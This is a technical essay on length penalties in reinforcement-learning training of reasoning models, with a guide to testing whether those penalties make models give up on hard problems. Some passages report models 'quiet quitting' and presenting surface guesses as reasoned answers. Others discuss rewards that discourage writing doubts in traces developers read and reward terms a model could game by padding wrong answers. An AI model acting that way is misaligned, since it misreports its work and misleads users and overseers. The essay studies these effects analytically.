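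Penalizing wrong answers does not encourage the model to hedge. Under the scoring that takes off 0.3 for a wrong answer, "2,047 is prime" and "2,047 is probably prime" both lose 0.3. The model can avoid the loss by abstaining, but it gains nothing by answering and saying it is unsure. To encourage hedging, the developer has to score it directly, for instance by rewarding stated confidence that matches the model's accuracy.

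It also matters which tokens the developer counts. Arora and Zanette define length over the model's full output, so their reward penalizes a caveat in the final answer as much as one in the reasoning. Lee and colleagues count only reasoning tokens, so their reward penalizes caveats in the trace but not in the answer. That choice leaves room for honest hedges that users can see, but it still discourages the model from writing its doubts in the trace, where the developer may also want to read them.

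This argument is about incentives, which a model may not follow closely. Expressions of doubt often come just before useful checks, so training that rewards the checks may preserve the doubt too. A length term may also remove empty hesitation along with real doubt, which would make the remaining doubts easier to notice.

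## Choosing a length term that spares hard problems

Peng and colleagues pointed out that a uniform penalty per token that is low enough to spare hard problems barely shortens responses to easy ones. Several newer designs instead vary the penalty according to how often the model solves the problem, how long the response already is, how training is going, or whether the model has already reached the right answer.

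### Scaling the price by the solve rate

The Adaptive Length Penalty, from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiplies the price by the share of sampled responses that are right:

reward = correctness − β × length × max(solve rate, 1/K)

K is the number of responses per problem, and β is the penalty per token on a problem the model always solves. The 1/K floor keeps a small penalty on problems that no response solved.

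In the earlier example, the model can answer at 1,000 tokens with a 0.20 chance of being right or at 9,000 with a 0.35 chance. If it does each half the time, its solve rate is 0.275. Stopping early then earns more reward only once β passes about 0.00007, compared with 0.00002 under a uniform penalty. On a problem ten times harder, with 16 responses, the floor lowers the threshold to about 0.00003, which is still 16 times the uniform penalty's threshold on that problem.

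Xiang and colleagues roughly halved the length of responses from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, their hardest test, accuracy rose from 22% to 24% and average length fell from 3,906 to 2,254 tokens. However, the test capped responses at 4,096 tokens. Many of the original model's attempts probably hit that limit, so the result can't show whether training removed long attempts that would have succeeded.

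In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later trained Qwen3-4B with and without the Adaptive Length Penalty. On four mathematics tests with a 16,384-token limit, responses averaged 7,389 tokens with the penalty and 7,767 without it, a saving of 5%. The saving would seem to be 33% if the penalty run were compared with the model before training, which averaged 11,078 tokens. Much of the difference between the two savings figures probably comes from the 6,144-token limit that both runs had in training. On HMMT 2026, the hardest of the four tests, accuracy was 27.8% with the penalty and 26.0% without it. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, responses were 9% longer with the penalty than without it.

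The main experiment used a β of 0.0000001, so 8,000 extra tokens lowered the reward by less than a thousandth of the reward for a right answer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify even a penalty this small. In a related run with a β one-tenth as large, average length on MATH-500 fell from 2,804 tokens to 1,063, though a 4,096-token training limit also contributed.

The same division would undo the reduction in the length penalty for unsolved problems. When every response is wrong, it cancels the factor of 1/K, just as it cancels any change in λ. Developers who want the solve rate to matter on such problems should therefore leave out the division.

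#### Relief for right answers only

ServiceNow's 15-billion-parameter model uses the solve rate differently. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, charge nothing below 14,000 tokens, and from there to the 16,000-token limit they subtract:

penalty = weight × (length − 14,000) / 2,000

The length penalty is multiplied by the solve rate for a right answer and by 1 for a wrong or unfinished one. If one response in eight is right, a right answer at 15,000 tokens loses 0.06, while a wrong one at the same length loses 0.5.

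This protects a long solution once the model has found it, but the model still earns more on average by giving up before the penalty starts. With a one-in-eight chance of success, finishing at 15,000 tokens earns −0.32 on average, while a wrong answer just below 14,000 tokens earns 0.

The reported results are nevertheless good. On AIME 2025, the model scored 73.3% before training (averaging 16,600 tokens), 71.7% after training with the weight fixed at 1 (11,100 tokens), and 78.3% after training with the solve-rate weight (11,300 tokens). The two trained versions differ only in the weight, so comparing them isolates the effect of the solve-rate weight, but not the effect of having a length term at all.

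The test has only 30 problems. Pardinas and colleagues grouped them by how often the fixed-weight model solved them, and accuracy on the six hardest rose from 10% to 22%. By their figures, though, about five-sixths of the net gain came from five problems of medium difficulty. Some gain in the harder groups would also appear by chance, because a problem can be placed there when the fixed-weight model happens to solve it less often than it normally would.

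### Lowering the price as responses get longer

Length can itself serve as a rough sign of difficulty. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give wrong answers 0 and right answers a bonus that shrinks with length. With the square root that they analyse, the reward for a right answer is:

reward = 1 + α / √length

At α = 4, shortening a correct answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.068 to the reward, while shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds only 0.008. In the stopping example, persisting earns 0.365 and stopping earns 0.225. Stopping would earn more only if the longer attempt multiplied the solve rate by less than about 1.08. The weakness is that a model already writing 9,000 tokens on an easy problem gains little reward by trimming a few hundred of them.

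With α = 4, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.7% to 55.7%, and average length fell from 12,816 tokens to 9,056. At α = 10, accuracy dropped to 42.3%. The training problems were all grade-school word problems with a 2,000-token limit, so training included none of the long solutions that the formula is meant to protect.

Ling and colleagues first tried GRPO but dropped it because dividing by the standard deviation made responses shrink very quickly. They switched to the subtraction-only method that Arora and Zanette used.

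### Waiting until the model is right

Short-RL, from Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After Youre Right*, limits when the length term applies as well as which responses it applies to. It adds one of two amounts to the reward for a right answer:

- 0.5, if the answer is within a set tolerance of the shortest right answer to the same problem
- 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest), if it is longer than that

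"Longest" also refers only to right answers. Wrong answers get no length term, and the term switches off altogether when accuracy on the current batch falls too far below the best so far. In the logic experiments, the tolerance was 200 tokens and the accuracy cutoff was 5 percentage points below the best.

The switch can turn the length term on while the model is still learning quickly, because the first batch always sets the record and a steadily improving run keeps setting new ones. In practice, though, Yuan and colleagues found that the term was often off early in training.

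Yuan and colleagues compared their length term with a control run that had none. On the DeepScaleR training setup, AIME 2024 accuracy was 30.0% with the term and 26.7% without it, a difference of one problem in 30. Averaged over training, responses used 33% fewer tokens with the term, which also reduced the compute needed for training. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 79% to 93% with 40% fewer tokens. When they instead applied the Kimi k1.5 length term from the start, responses collapsed to very short lengths and accuracy became unstable.

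None of these conditions depends on difficulty. If a group contains right answers at both 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, the short one earns a reward of 1.5 and the long one earns 0.5. At the example's solve rates, stopping earns 0.30 on average and persisting earns 0.175. The longer attempt would have to be three times as likely to succeed to earn the same average reward, so a lucky short guess on a hard problem can make careful work less rewarding than stopping early.

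### Charging only after the first right answer

At Amazon, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, leave the search for an answer free and charge for what follows it:

reward = correctness − (tokens after the first right answer / all tokens)

The penalty applies only if the final answer is right. A response that first reaches the right answer at token 2,000 and ends at token 8,000 loses 0.75. If responses end as soon as they reach their answer, stopping earns 0.20 and persisting earns 0.35 in the example, the same as they would without a length term.

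The length penalty discourages checking instead, because the model can't limit its checks to first answers that are wrong. Suppose the first answer has a 90% chance of being right and a check would fix half of the errors. Checking raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, but it also reduces the reward in the 90% of cases where the answer was already right. It therefore raises the expected reward only if it takes up less than about 5.6% of the response. If the first answer has only a 50% chance of being right, the check can take up almost half of the response and still raise the expected reward.

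This pattern is sensible, but a model could also avoid the penalty by checking its work before it writes the answer down. The method also needs a reliable way to identify where the model first reaches the right answer. If the answer is 2, that number may appear in the working long before the model has solved the problem.

Rakotonirina and colleagues combined the reward with fine-tuning on traces whose closing summaries they had removed. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7% with 28% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.8% to 72.2% with 40% fewer. On the AIME problems, the 8B model's responses became about a third shorter. The researchers also noticed that the trained model confirmed answers by a second method less often, and suggested this may affect its accuracy.

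### DLER and the case for better optimisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that the design of the penalty matters less than the training algorithm used with it. They used a hard cut-off, giving no reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. Early in training, all 16 responses to each of nearly half the problems scored 0, so the model learned mostly from problems it could already solve with short responses.

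They made three changes to GRPO. They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. They also raised the limit on how far one step can increase a token's probability, because the old limit often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin new lines of reasoning. Finally, they replaced problems whose responses all scored the same with newly sampled ones.

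With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.6%, compared with 55.4% before training, while its average response length on that test fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. Under the same recipe, more elaborate length terms only changed the balance between accuracy and length.

These results show that poor optimisation can cause much of the damage, but they don't rule out harm from the cut-off itself. The training used 40,000 competition-level problems and may have taught the model new skills that offset a loss from the cut-off. Running the same recipe without the cut-off would show whether it did. The stronger Nemotron-8B did lose accuracy, from 66.4% to 63.5% with a 6,000-token limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training problems that were too easy for the model, but harm from the cut-off would also be easier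 to see in a model that had little left to learn from those problems. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down to 70%, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and still used 46% fewer tokens across the five tests.

A 9,000-token solution earns no reward under a 4,000-token limit, whichever algorithm is used. Better optimisation can help the model find a shorter solution if one exists. If not, every response scores 0 and the problem is discarded from training.

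A difficulty-aware version lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on problems the model solves at least half the time. On AIME 2024, it shortened responses by a further 11%, and accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

### CARE and partly solvable problems

He et al. question the assumption that harder problems deserve more tokens. They sampled 64 responses per problem and compared accuracy at different lengths. Length made a clear difference on problems with solve rates between 0.25 and 0.75, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses. Length made little difference on easier or harder problems.

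Part of this pattern follows from the method. The length scale is centred on the right answers, so accuracy tends to peak near its centre. Accuracy also has little room to vary when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. The analysis left out problems with fewer than three right responses, so its results don't cover problems the model never solves. A rise in solve rate from 0.02 to 0.035 would be barely visible on such a graph, but a user may find it worth the tokens.

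Their training experiments are more worrying for anyone planning a uniform length penalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with the reward correctness − length / 6,144, a penalty eight times the λ of 0.00002 in the earlier examples. The 4B model's average response length fell at first, then rose again. Its correct responses kept getting shorter while its wrong ones got longer, and fewer responses reached a readable answer. The 1.7B model's responses collapsed after about 35 steps and its accuracy fell, while the 8B model stayed fairly stable.

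He and colleagues suspect that the pressure damaged the 4B model's ability to complete a solution. Another possible cause is the averaging over response length in the GRPO formula they give.

Their alternative, CARE, lets each group decide whether length should count for or against a response. It splits the 16 responses into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy:

reward = correctness + d × length / 6,144

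Here d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. A group whose responses are all right or all wrong therefore gets no length term.

Compared with the control run, the 4B model trained with CARE scored higher on HMMT 2026 (28.6% vs. 26.0%) and used 11% fewer tokens over the four tests. The 8B model gained only 0.6 percentage points on HMMT.

One weakness is that a single right answer among 16 can set the direction for the whole group. When He and colleagues recalculated d from eight randomly chosen responses, the result matched the full group's direction only about 74% of the time. The length term is also large. When d is +1, a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens earns 0.98, not far below the 1.16 for a right answer of 1,000 tokens, so the model could learn to pad its wrong answers.

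### When the solve rate is zero

A problem can have a solve rate of zero for reasons other than difficulty. It may need more tokens than the limit allows, the answer key may be wrong, or the question may have no answer. In the missing-file example, even asking for the file scores 0 unless the key gives credit for it.

The Adaptive Length Penalty treats this question as one of the hardest in the training set, so it reduces the penalty most where further reasoning is useless. With β at 0.00002 and 16 responses, a 9,000-token guess loses only 0.011 more reward than a 200-token request for the file. At the full penalty rate, the difference would be 0.176.

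The other designs handle such a question differently:

| Length term | Effect when no response is right |
|---|---|
| Adaptive Length Penalty, without division | Weak pressure to be brief |
| Adaptive Length Penalty, with division | Full pressure to be brief |
| Apriel-Reasoner | Full penalty, but only above 14,000 tokens |
| Powered penalty, Short-RL, charge after first right answer | No length term |
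| DLER | Training discards the question |
| CARE | No length term |

Without a length term, the model learns nothing about when to stop from a question that has no answer. It will probably fall back on what it learned from difficult problems that do have answers, which may be to keep going.

Solve rate can also make a problem look easier than it is. A model that guesses whether 2,039 is prime will be right about half the time, so the Adaptive Length Penalty applies half its full penalty even if the model has tested no divisors.

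For questions known to be unanswerable, the developer can give full credit for abstaining. As the model learns to abstain, for example by asking for a missing file, the solve rate rises and so does the length penalty per token, which encourages the model to ask promptly. For the remaining unsolved questions, the developer can sample again with a much larger token budget. If some responses now succeed, the question was hard and should keep its lower penalty. If none do, someone should check the question and its answer key before using them in training.

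### What the makers of released models disclose

Pardinas and colleagues list Qwen 3.5, GLM, Kimi K2 and Nemotron-Cascade among recent open-weight models, and note that developers of such models often do not fully disclose their training recipes. Their own report gives the formula and settings of its length term, but they did not release the trained weights.

Moonshot published the formula for Kimi k1.5's length term. According to Yuan and colleagues, Moonshot applied it only in a later stage of training, after noting that early use could do harm. Using the formula from the start of training is therefore a different method.

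DeepSeek ties its length penalties to the reasoning mode or effort setting that the user chooses. The user can choose more persistence, but has to know in advance which problems need it. The Metis-1.6 report also discloses its rule, which halves the reward for longer correct answers.

To repeat the stopping calculation for a released model, an evaluator needs to know whether the length penalty applies to wrong answers, how large it is relative to the reward for a right answer, and whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Without these details, the evaluator can find out how the length term affected the model only by testing the finished model.

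### Which term to try first

For most developers, a reasonable starting point is a small length penalty on correct answers only, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. It is simple and doesn't penalize failed attempts for their length. More elaborate designs are worth trying if a control run shows that this one shortens responses too little or reduces accuracy too much.

| Length term | What speaks for it | Side effect to test first |
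|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Length Penalty | Lower price on rarely solved problems, with no extra sampling | Long reasoning on unanswerable questions; with division, giving up on unsolved problems |
| Apriel-Reasoner | Higher accuracy than a fixed penalty in a matched comparison | Giving up just before the penalty starts |
| Powered penalty | Little pressure on long right answers, with no need to estimate difficulty | Lost accuracy on problems longer than those in training |
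| Short-RL | Cheaper training, and results against a control run | Early guesses on problems with few right answers |
| Charge after the first right answer | No charge for the search itself | Skipped checks, especially by a second method |
| Cut-off with DLER | Very large savings from a simple rule | Giving up on problems that need more than the limit |
| CARE | Fewer tokens and higher average accuracy than the control run | Padded wrong answers |

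## Setting up a comparison that separates giving up from sensible stopping

Suppose a length-trained model uses 2,000 tokens on a hard problem and gets it wrong. It may have given up, or it may have stopped where more work would not have helped. The trace can look the same in both cases. A short trace also doesn't show that the length term made the model stop, because several studies that did not test a length term have found that models put in less effort as problems get harder.

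### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), from Apple, is the best-known of these studies. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The study took 25 samples per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

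As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more reasoning tokens. They began to use fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, even though most responses were well below the token limit. The drop in token use was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

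Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test counted not writing out the whole solution as failing to solve the puzzle. A puzzle with N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for 12 disks but not 13. Some models stopped partway, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together, had no solution. A boat that holds three cannot take six or more pairs across.

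Apple's researchers accepted the point about River Crossing and restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer, but replied that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves would take only about 2,550 tokens. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, so the models were making mistakes long before they ran out of tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

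Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed most of the need for long outputs, but the model still began to fail at Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks. It solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, and had little trouble with the three-pair version that the models Apple tested had failed.

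The Tower of Hanoi results from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also show how a token count can mislead. Total tokens fell on the larger puzzles partly because a run ended at its first mistake, so runs with early mistakes used few tokens. Tokens per request are a fairer measure, and they report that these also dropped once the puzzle was too hard for the model. When they had two copies of the model work on the puzzle together, token use stayed high even in failed runs, and the copies often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

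The objections weaken Apple's claim about a fundamental limit, but not its finding that effort fell. Stopping early was sensible if the models would have failed anyway, but none of these experiments tested whether they would have solved more puzzles if they had kept reasoning from the point where they stopped.

### From working to guessing

A fall in tokens can also reflect a change of method. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce a particular string. They used 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each type and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 70.4% of the time. Every model fell to near chance on the largest grammars.

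Token use peaked at around 10% of the limit, on fairly short strings, and then declined. To see what had changed, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the working of three GPT-4.1 models as either rule-based or a guess from surface features. The share of rule-based answers also peaked early, then fell quickly. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that did not appear in the grammar either.

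Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", and suspect the same of o3 and o4-mini, whose traces OpenAI hides. But some of it may have been a reasonable response to the amount of work required. With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length. If a 10-symbol string takes a tenth of the token limit, a 50-symbol string would take 125 times as much, or 12.5 times the limit. A model that can't finish the full method within the limit has to take a shortcut or say that it can't answer. It is more clearly at fault if it presents a guess as a worked answer.

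### Failed attempts that run long

Other evidence suggests that models persist too long. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six open-weight reasoning models on the same problems. The main test used visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule behind a grid pattern. Within the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. At comparable lengths, the failed traces also contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm".

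The pattern was less clear on a test of relational reasoning. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, but each model had made only five to eight errors. A more general weakness is that the data contain only one response per model for each problem, so the comparison is between different models, and a stronger model may be both quicker and more often right.

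Larger samples of models show the same tendency. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that wrong answers used an average of 23% more tokens than right ones across 25 models, and 86% more for GPT-5. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that the median failed attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 used four to six times as many tokens as the median successful one, and concludes that a larger budget would not help much on the hard items. That seems plausible, but the token counts alone don't establish it, because hard items take longer and fail more often.

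These results are compatible with the Apple findings, because a model can use fewer tokens on the hardest problems and still use more on its failures than on its successes. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in the same model. Its benchmark has 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens when it was wrong and 43,800 when it was right. Its failed attempts also got shorter as the problems got harder, from 101,700 tokens on problems with known solutions to 73,900 on those whose solutions would be major breakthroughs.

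DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar decline, from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens. In one trace it wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submitted a guess. The length penalties DeepSeek used to train V4's reasoning modes may have caused this behavior, but there was no control run to test that. Stopping after 55,000 tokens may also be sensible on a problem that no mathematician has solved.

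### Promising ideas dropped too early

A model can also give up inside a long trace. Researchers call this underthinking, which *SteadyThought* (2026) defines as leaving a line of reasoning that could have led to the right answer. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found it to be more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, wrong responses contained 418% more switches between approaches and 225% more tokens than right ones. To check whether the abandoned ideas could have worked, the researchers split each response into lines of reasoning and gave them, along with the correct answer, to two other models. They counted a line as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to that answer. By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line.

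I would not put much weight on the 70% figure. When the researchers checked the method, it wrongly approved about 18% of incorrect lines. If such errors were independent, a response with six incorrect lines would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved.

The paper also defines an underthinking score, averaged over wrong responses:

score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct line / all tokens)

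In its example, the first correct line of reasoning ends at token 411 of 7,681, so the score, which is the share of tokens after that point, is 0.946. A response with no correct line of reasoning scores 0. This measure is unsuitable for judging a length term because cutting a response short can improve its score. If the same response had stopped at 1,000 tokens, its score would have improved to 0.589, although the model would have abandoned the same idea at the same point.

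Better evidence comes from an intervention that made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the abandoned ideas were therefore probably worth pursuing, at least for the weaker model. Telling DeepSeek-R1 not to give up halfway did not help, but the same prompt also asked it to be brief.

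### Three models to compare

To isolate the length term, a developer should run the same tests on the starting model, a control run and the length-trained model.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Starting model and control run | The effect of the rest of the training |
| Control run and length-trained model | The effect of the length term |
| Starting model and length-trained model | The total change for the user |

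The control run should have the same starting weights, problems, number of steps, token limit and advantage formula as the length-trained run. If the length term is a hard cut-off, the control run needs a limit high enough that few responses reach it. Without a control run, the length term that He and colleagues tested would have seemed to save far more tokens than it did.

The starting model is still a useful comparison. If the control run and the length-trained model both stop earlier than it does, the cause is probably something they share, such as the token limit in training.

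The test problems should have known answers and not appear in the training data. To report hard problems separately, a developer should choose them using extra samples from the control run and leave those samples out of the final results. Otherwise, some problems would count as hard only because the control run's samples happened to be worse than usual, which would make the other models look better by comparison.

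### Assigning token budgets at random

Comparing accuracy at the lengths a model chooses doesn't show what extra tokens do, because models tend to both write more and make more errors on harder problems. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate computers, models that reasoned more succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.70 across ten models. Yet turning up the reasoning effort improved five of the models, made no significant difference to four and harmed only one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often got caught in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps.

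Wang proposes a randomised experiment instead. The same model attempts the same problem many times, and the developer randomly assigns a token budget to each attempt. Five budgets, doubling from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, would cover most uses. The prompt should not mention the budget, since the model might change its approach in response.

If the model reaches its budget before finishing, the developer has to make it answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes doing this by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. The developer should use the same method for all three models.

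The result is a curve of accuracy against budget for each model. If the length-trained model is more accurate than the control run at 4,000 tokens and equal to it at 32,000, training has made it more efficient. If its curve levels off at a smaller budget and a lower accuracy, it may be giving up. The curve alone isn't enough to tell, because a budget is only an upper limit, and a model that always stops at 3,000 tokens will score about the same with a budget of 4,000 as with 32,000.

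### Making a stopped model continue

A continuation test shows what the model would have gained by going on:

1. Collect traces that the model ended by itself, including those with right answers.
2. Remove the marker that ends the reasoning, add a short phrase such as "Wait", and let the model write a fixed number of extra tokens.
3. Get a final answer from both the original trace and the extended one, using the same method.
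4. Subtract the answers that changed from right to wrong from those that changed from wrong to right.
5. Repeat the test on the control run and the starting model.

*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, includes a similar test. The test starts once a model's answer has settled, typically after about 540 tokens. Across 387 questions, accuracy was 49.4% when the model stopped there and wrote its answer, and 53.2% when it carried on as normal. The reported loss from stopping was 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.3. Carrying on took an average of 2,388 more tokens per question, or about 61,000 for each additional right answer.

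The same experiment shows why step 3 matters. Taking the settled answer directly from the trace gave accuracy 13.7 points lower than normal reasoning. Letting the model write out an answer closed most of that gap, so stopping early caused little of it.

Continuing a trace can improve accuracy even when no length term is involved. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that adding a long extra input to a prompt made traces shorter. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of those traces helped both tested models recover some of the lost accuracy, and they recovered more when the long input was removed for the continuation.

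In other tasks, models already stop at a sensible point. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) forced eight models to keep reasoning about their translations, and 55 of 64 quality scores fell.

The phrase used to make a model continue can affect the result. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Making it continue with "Wait" raised the score to 80.1%, while "Critique" lowered it to 76.1%. Trying two or three phrases is therefore worthwhile, and using the same ones for every model is essential.

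If the length-trained model gains nothing from continuing, the developer can have the control model continue the same stopped traces. If the control model succeeds, that would suggest that the traces were still worth continuing and that the length-trained model has become worse at using extra tokens.

To test for underthinking, the developer can restart the model from the point where it abandoned a line of reasoning and make words that signal a change of approach less likely. If this gives higher accuracy than normal sampling from the same point, the model was dropping the idea too early.

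### Sorting the results

More work is worthwhile only if it raises the solve rate enough to justify the extra tokens. If a right answer is worth 100,000 tokens to the user, 4,000 extra tokens have to raise the solve rate by at least 4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

For traces that the model stopped, the continuation test measures this gain. For long traces, the developer can cut them back and ask for an answer from the shorter version, as Guan and colleagues did. This gives four possible outcomes:

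| Outcome | What the model did | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible stopping | Stopped | Continuing gains too little to justify the tokens |
| Giving up | Stopped | Continuing gains enough to justify the tokens |
| Futile persistence | Continued | Cutting back loses less than the saved tokens are worth |
| Useful persistence | Continued | Cutting back loses more than the saved tokens are worth |

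These labels apply to groups of attempts, not single traces. An attempt with a good chance of success is worth making even if it happens to fail, and one lucky continuation doesn't show that the model gave up.

Suppose the control run solves 35% of a set of hard problems and the length-trained model solves 27%. With 4,000 extra tokens per problem, the control run rises to 36% and the length-trained model to 33%. If a right answer is worth 100,000 tokens, the extra tokens are justified only if they raise accuracy by at least 4 points. The control run gained 1 point, so it was stopping sensibly, while the length-trained model gained 6, so it was giving up.

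A gap of 3 points remains after both models continue. The length-trained model may have lost some skill, or may have made mistakes early in its traces that it can't recover from. It may also need more than 4,000 extra tokens, so the developer should test a longer continuation before deciding.

### How many samples to take

Small tests can miss changes that matter. In a spelling test discussed later, under skipped work, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. With 100 independent samples from each model, the standard error of the difference is:

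√(0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) = 0.044

The fall of 0.10 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence of a fall, but its size remains quite uncertain.

With the same 100 samples, a fall from 94% to 91% would be only 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. To reach 2.3 standard errors, each model would need:

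n = (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09) × (2.29 / 0.03)² ≈ 806

Even that leaves a fair chance of missing a real 3-point fall, because the measured fall will often be smaller than the true one. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. This replaces 2.29 in the formula with 2.80. Harder problems need still more samples, because the results vary most when the solve rate is near 50%:

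| Fall in accuracy | Samples per model for 2.3 standard errors | Samples per model for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 94% to 84% | 100 | 150 |
| 94% to 91% | 806 | 1,206 |
| 35% to 32% | 2,592 | 3,882 |

These figures assume that every sample is independent. Repeated attempts at the same problem are not, so 1,200 samples from 30 problems give the developer less information than one sample from each of 1,200 problems. The developer can correct for this by giving every model the same problems, calculating the change in solve rate for each problem, and basing the standard error on how much those changes vary. *VERS* accounts for this dependence in its interval by grouping results by question.

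The number of problems limits what the test can detect. Suppose the length term lowers solve rates by 3 points on average, but the effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 30 problems, the size of an AIME test set, the standard error can't fall below 15 / √30 = 2.7 points, however many times the models attempt each one. An 80% chance of detecting the fall would require about 200 problems even with unlimited attempts, and closer to 500 with eight attempts per model on each problem.

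Two control runs that differ only in their random seed may also score differently, and more test samples won't remove that difference. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between one control run and one length-trained run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from seed variation alone. A developer who wants to attribute a 3-point fall to the length term should train each version at least two or three times.

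## Testing persistence on hard problems

To find out whether a length term has made a model less persistent, a developer can measure accuracy separately on easy and hard problems at several token budgets, including some far larger than the one used in training. An average score at the training budget can hide a loss of persistence because gains on easy problems can offset losses on hard ones, and because a model that no longer benefits from extra tokens will look normal until someone gives it more.

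### Choosing budgets and problems

If the prompt doesn't mention a limit, the developer can get the whole accuracy curve from one set of long responses instead of rerunning the test for every budget. What a model writes under an 8,000-token limit is then the first 8,000 tokens of what it would have written under a larger one. At each budget, a response counts as right if it finished within that budget with the right answer.

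*Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) points out that counting responses as wrong when they reach the token limit confuses how long a model reasons with whether it finishes. The paper tests a change to a model's memory that shortens its reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, the change seemed to save a 9-billion-parameter model only 3.1% of its reasoning tokens at a budget of 4,096 tokens, but 11.1% at 16,384 and 22.6% at 34,000. When a small budget cuts off most responses both with and without the change, their average lengths are bound to be similar. Developers should therefore report the share of unfinished responses alongside accuracy and length.

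Hard problems need their own score because they are often a small part of a test set. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a report on models trained to make decisions, groups test examples by how much the model wrote on them before reinforcement learning. The length penalty applied only above 2,048 tokens. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points on examples that had needed fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had needed 2,048 to 4,095. These changes also reflect the rest of the training, so comparing penalty settings comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect. On decisions that need a lot of computation, accuracy was 61.7% with no length penalty and 52.9% when the penalty started at 512 tokens. Accuracy on the general held-out set varied by at most 0.6 points across the settings, so that score alone would have revealed almost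 none of this drop.

The test should also include problems unlike those in training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied the token limit used in training on mathematics problems. Accuracy on problems similar to the training set showed no clear improvement once the limit passed 256 tokens, but accuracy on different problems kept rising throughout the range tested. The pattern was the same when every model had 4,096 tokens at test time, so the training limit was the main cause. A developer who tested only on familiar problems would have concluded that 256 tokens was enough.

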